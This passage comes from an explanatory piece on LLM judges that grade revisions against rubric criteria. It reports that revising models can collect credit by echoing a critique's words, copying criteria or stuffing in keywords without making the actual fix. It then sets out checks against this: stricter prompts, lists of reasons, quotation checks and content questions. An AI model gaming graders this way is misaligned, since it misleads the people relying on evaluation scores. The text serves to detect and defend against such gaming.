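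Rewording can also cause new errors. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, cites work in which minor changes to the rubric shifted safety judges' verdicts on the same behaviour. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, judges agreed with people much less after a model expanded and rephrased the criteria. It is safer to score each point with both wordings and have a person read the cases where the verdict changes.

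**Asking for the content.** Rewording the question won't help much if a mention is still enough for a "yes". In Fan and Yoon's example, a remark about regional differences can satisfy the criterion that a response "considers" the patient's location. "Asks for the patient's location" is harder to satisfy with a remark. For (d), the judge could list the reasons the summary gives before answering yes or no. An empty list rules out a "yes", and a reason still counts if its wording differs from the critique's.

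Fan and Yoon also use a second model that sees only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about its content. They keep only questions that this model can't answer without the response. A question for (d) might be why most control patients left, with one correct option from the trial paper and three wrong ones. The empty sentence doesn't help the model choose, while the fix helps as much without the echo as with it. The method needs someone who knows the right answer, and it doesn't suit requests about tone or length. Fan and Yoon's reported accuracy gains are for models trained with their full method, so they don't show how much this check improves verdicts.

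The 2025 paper *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* describes an experiment at the machine-learning conference ICLR in which reviewers received feedback on their reviews and could revise them. The study's judge had to answer "false" if the original comment remained word for word, and to accept only changes that were "clear and quite explicit". The second rule is a reasonable guard against vague edits, but it could favour a reviser that announces its changes in the critic's own terms over one that makes them without announcing them.

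**Warning the judge.** For their final comparisons, Wang and colleagues told another judge, GPT-4o-mini, to give no credit for the tricks of copying criteria and stuffing in keywords. They also told it not to let an empty claim cancel real evidence elsewhere in the response. The second instruction is worth copying because a good revision may say that it gives reasons and then give them, and a judge looking for tricks could deny it credit.

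**Quotations.** An accurate quotation of the empty sentence in (d) proves that the words are present, but the editor asked for reasons.

When Wang and colleagues regraded the flagged answers, the stricter prompt alone lowered the average from 0.830 to 0.422. Checking the quotations afterwards lowered it only a little further, to 0.404. This check removed credit where the quoted text was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer. The stricter prompt had already required quotations as well as giving a warning, so the first drop combines the effects of both.

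A program can make quotations from the revision more useful by deleting the critique's words from them. "Seven control patients dropped out after moving away" still contains "seven" and "after moving away", while a sentence that only echoes the critique keeps little beyond "the reasons are explained". A person should then read the quotations that have few words left. Some will be proper fixes, because an editor who asks for the word "placebo" in the title wants that exact word there.
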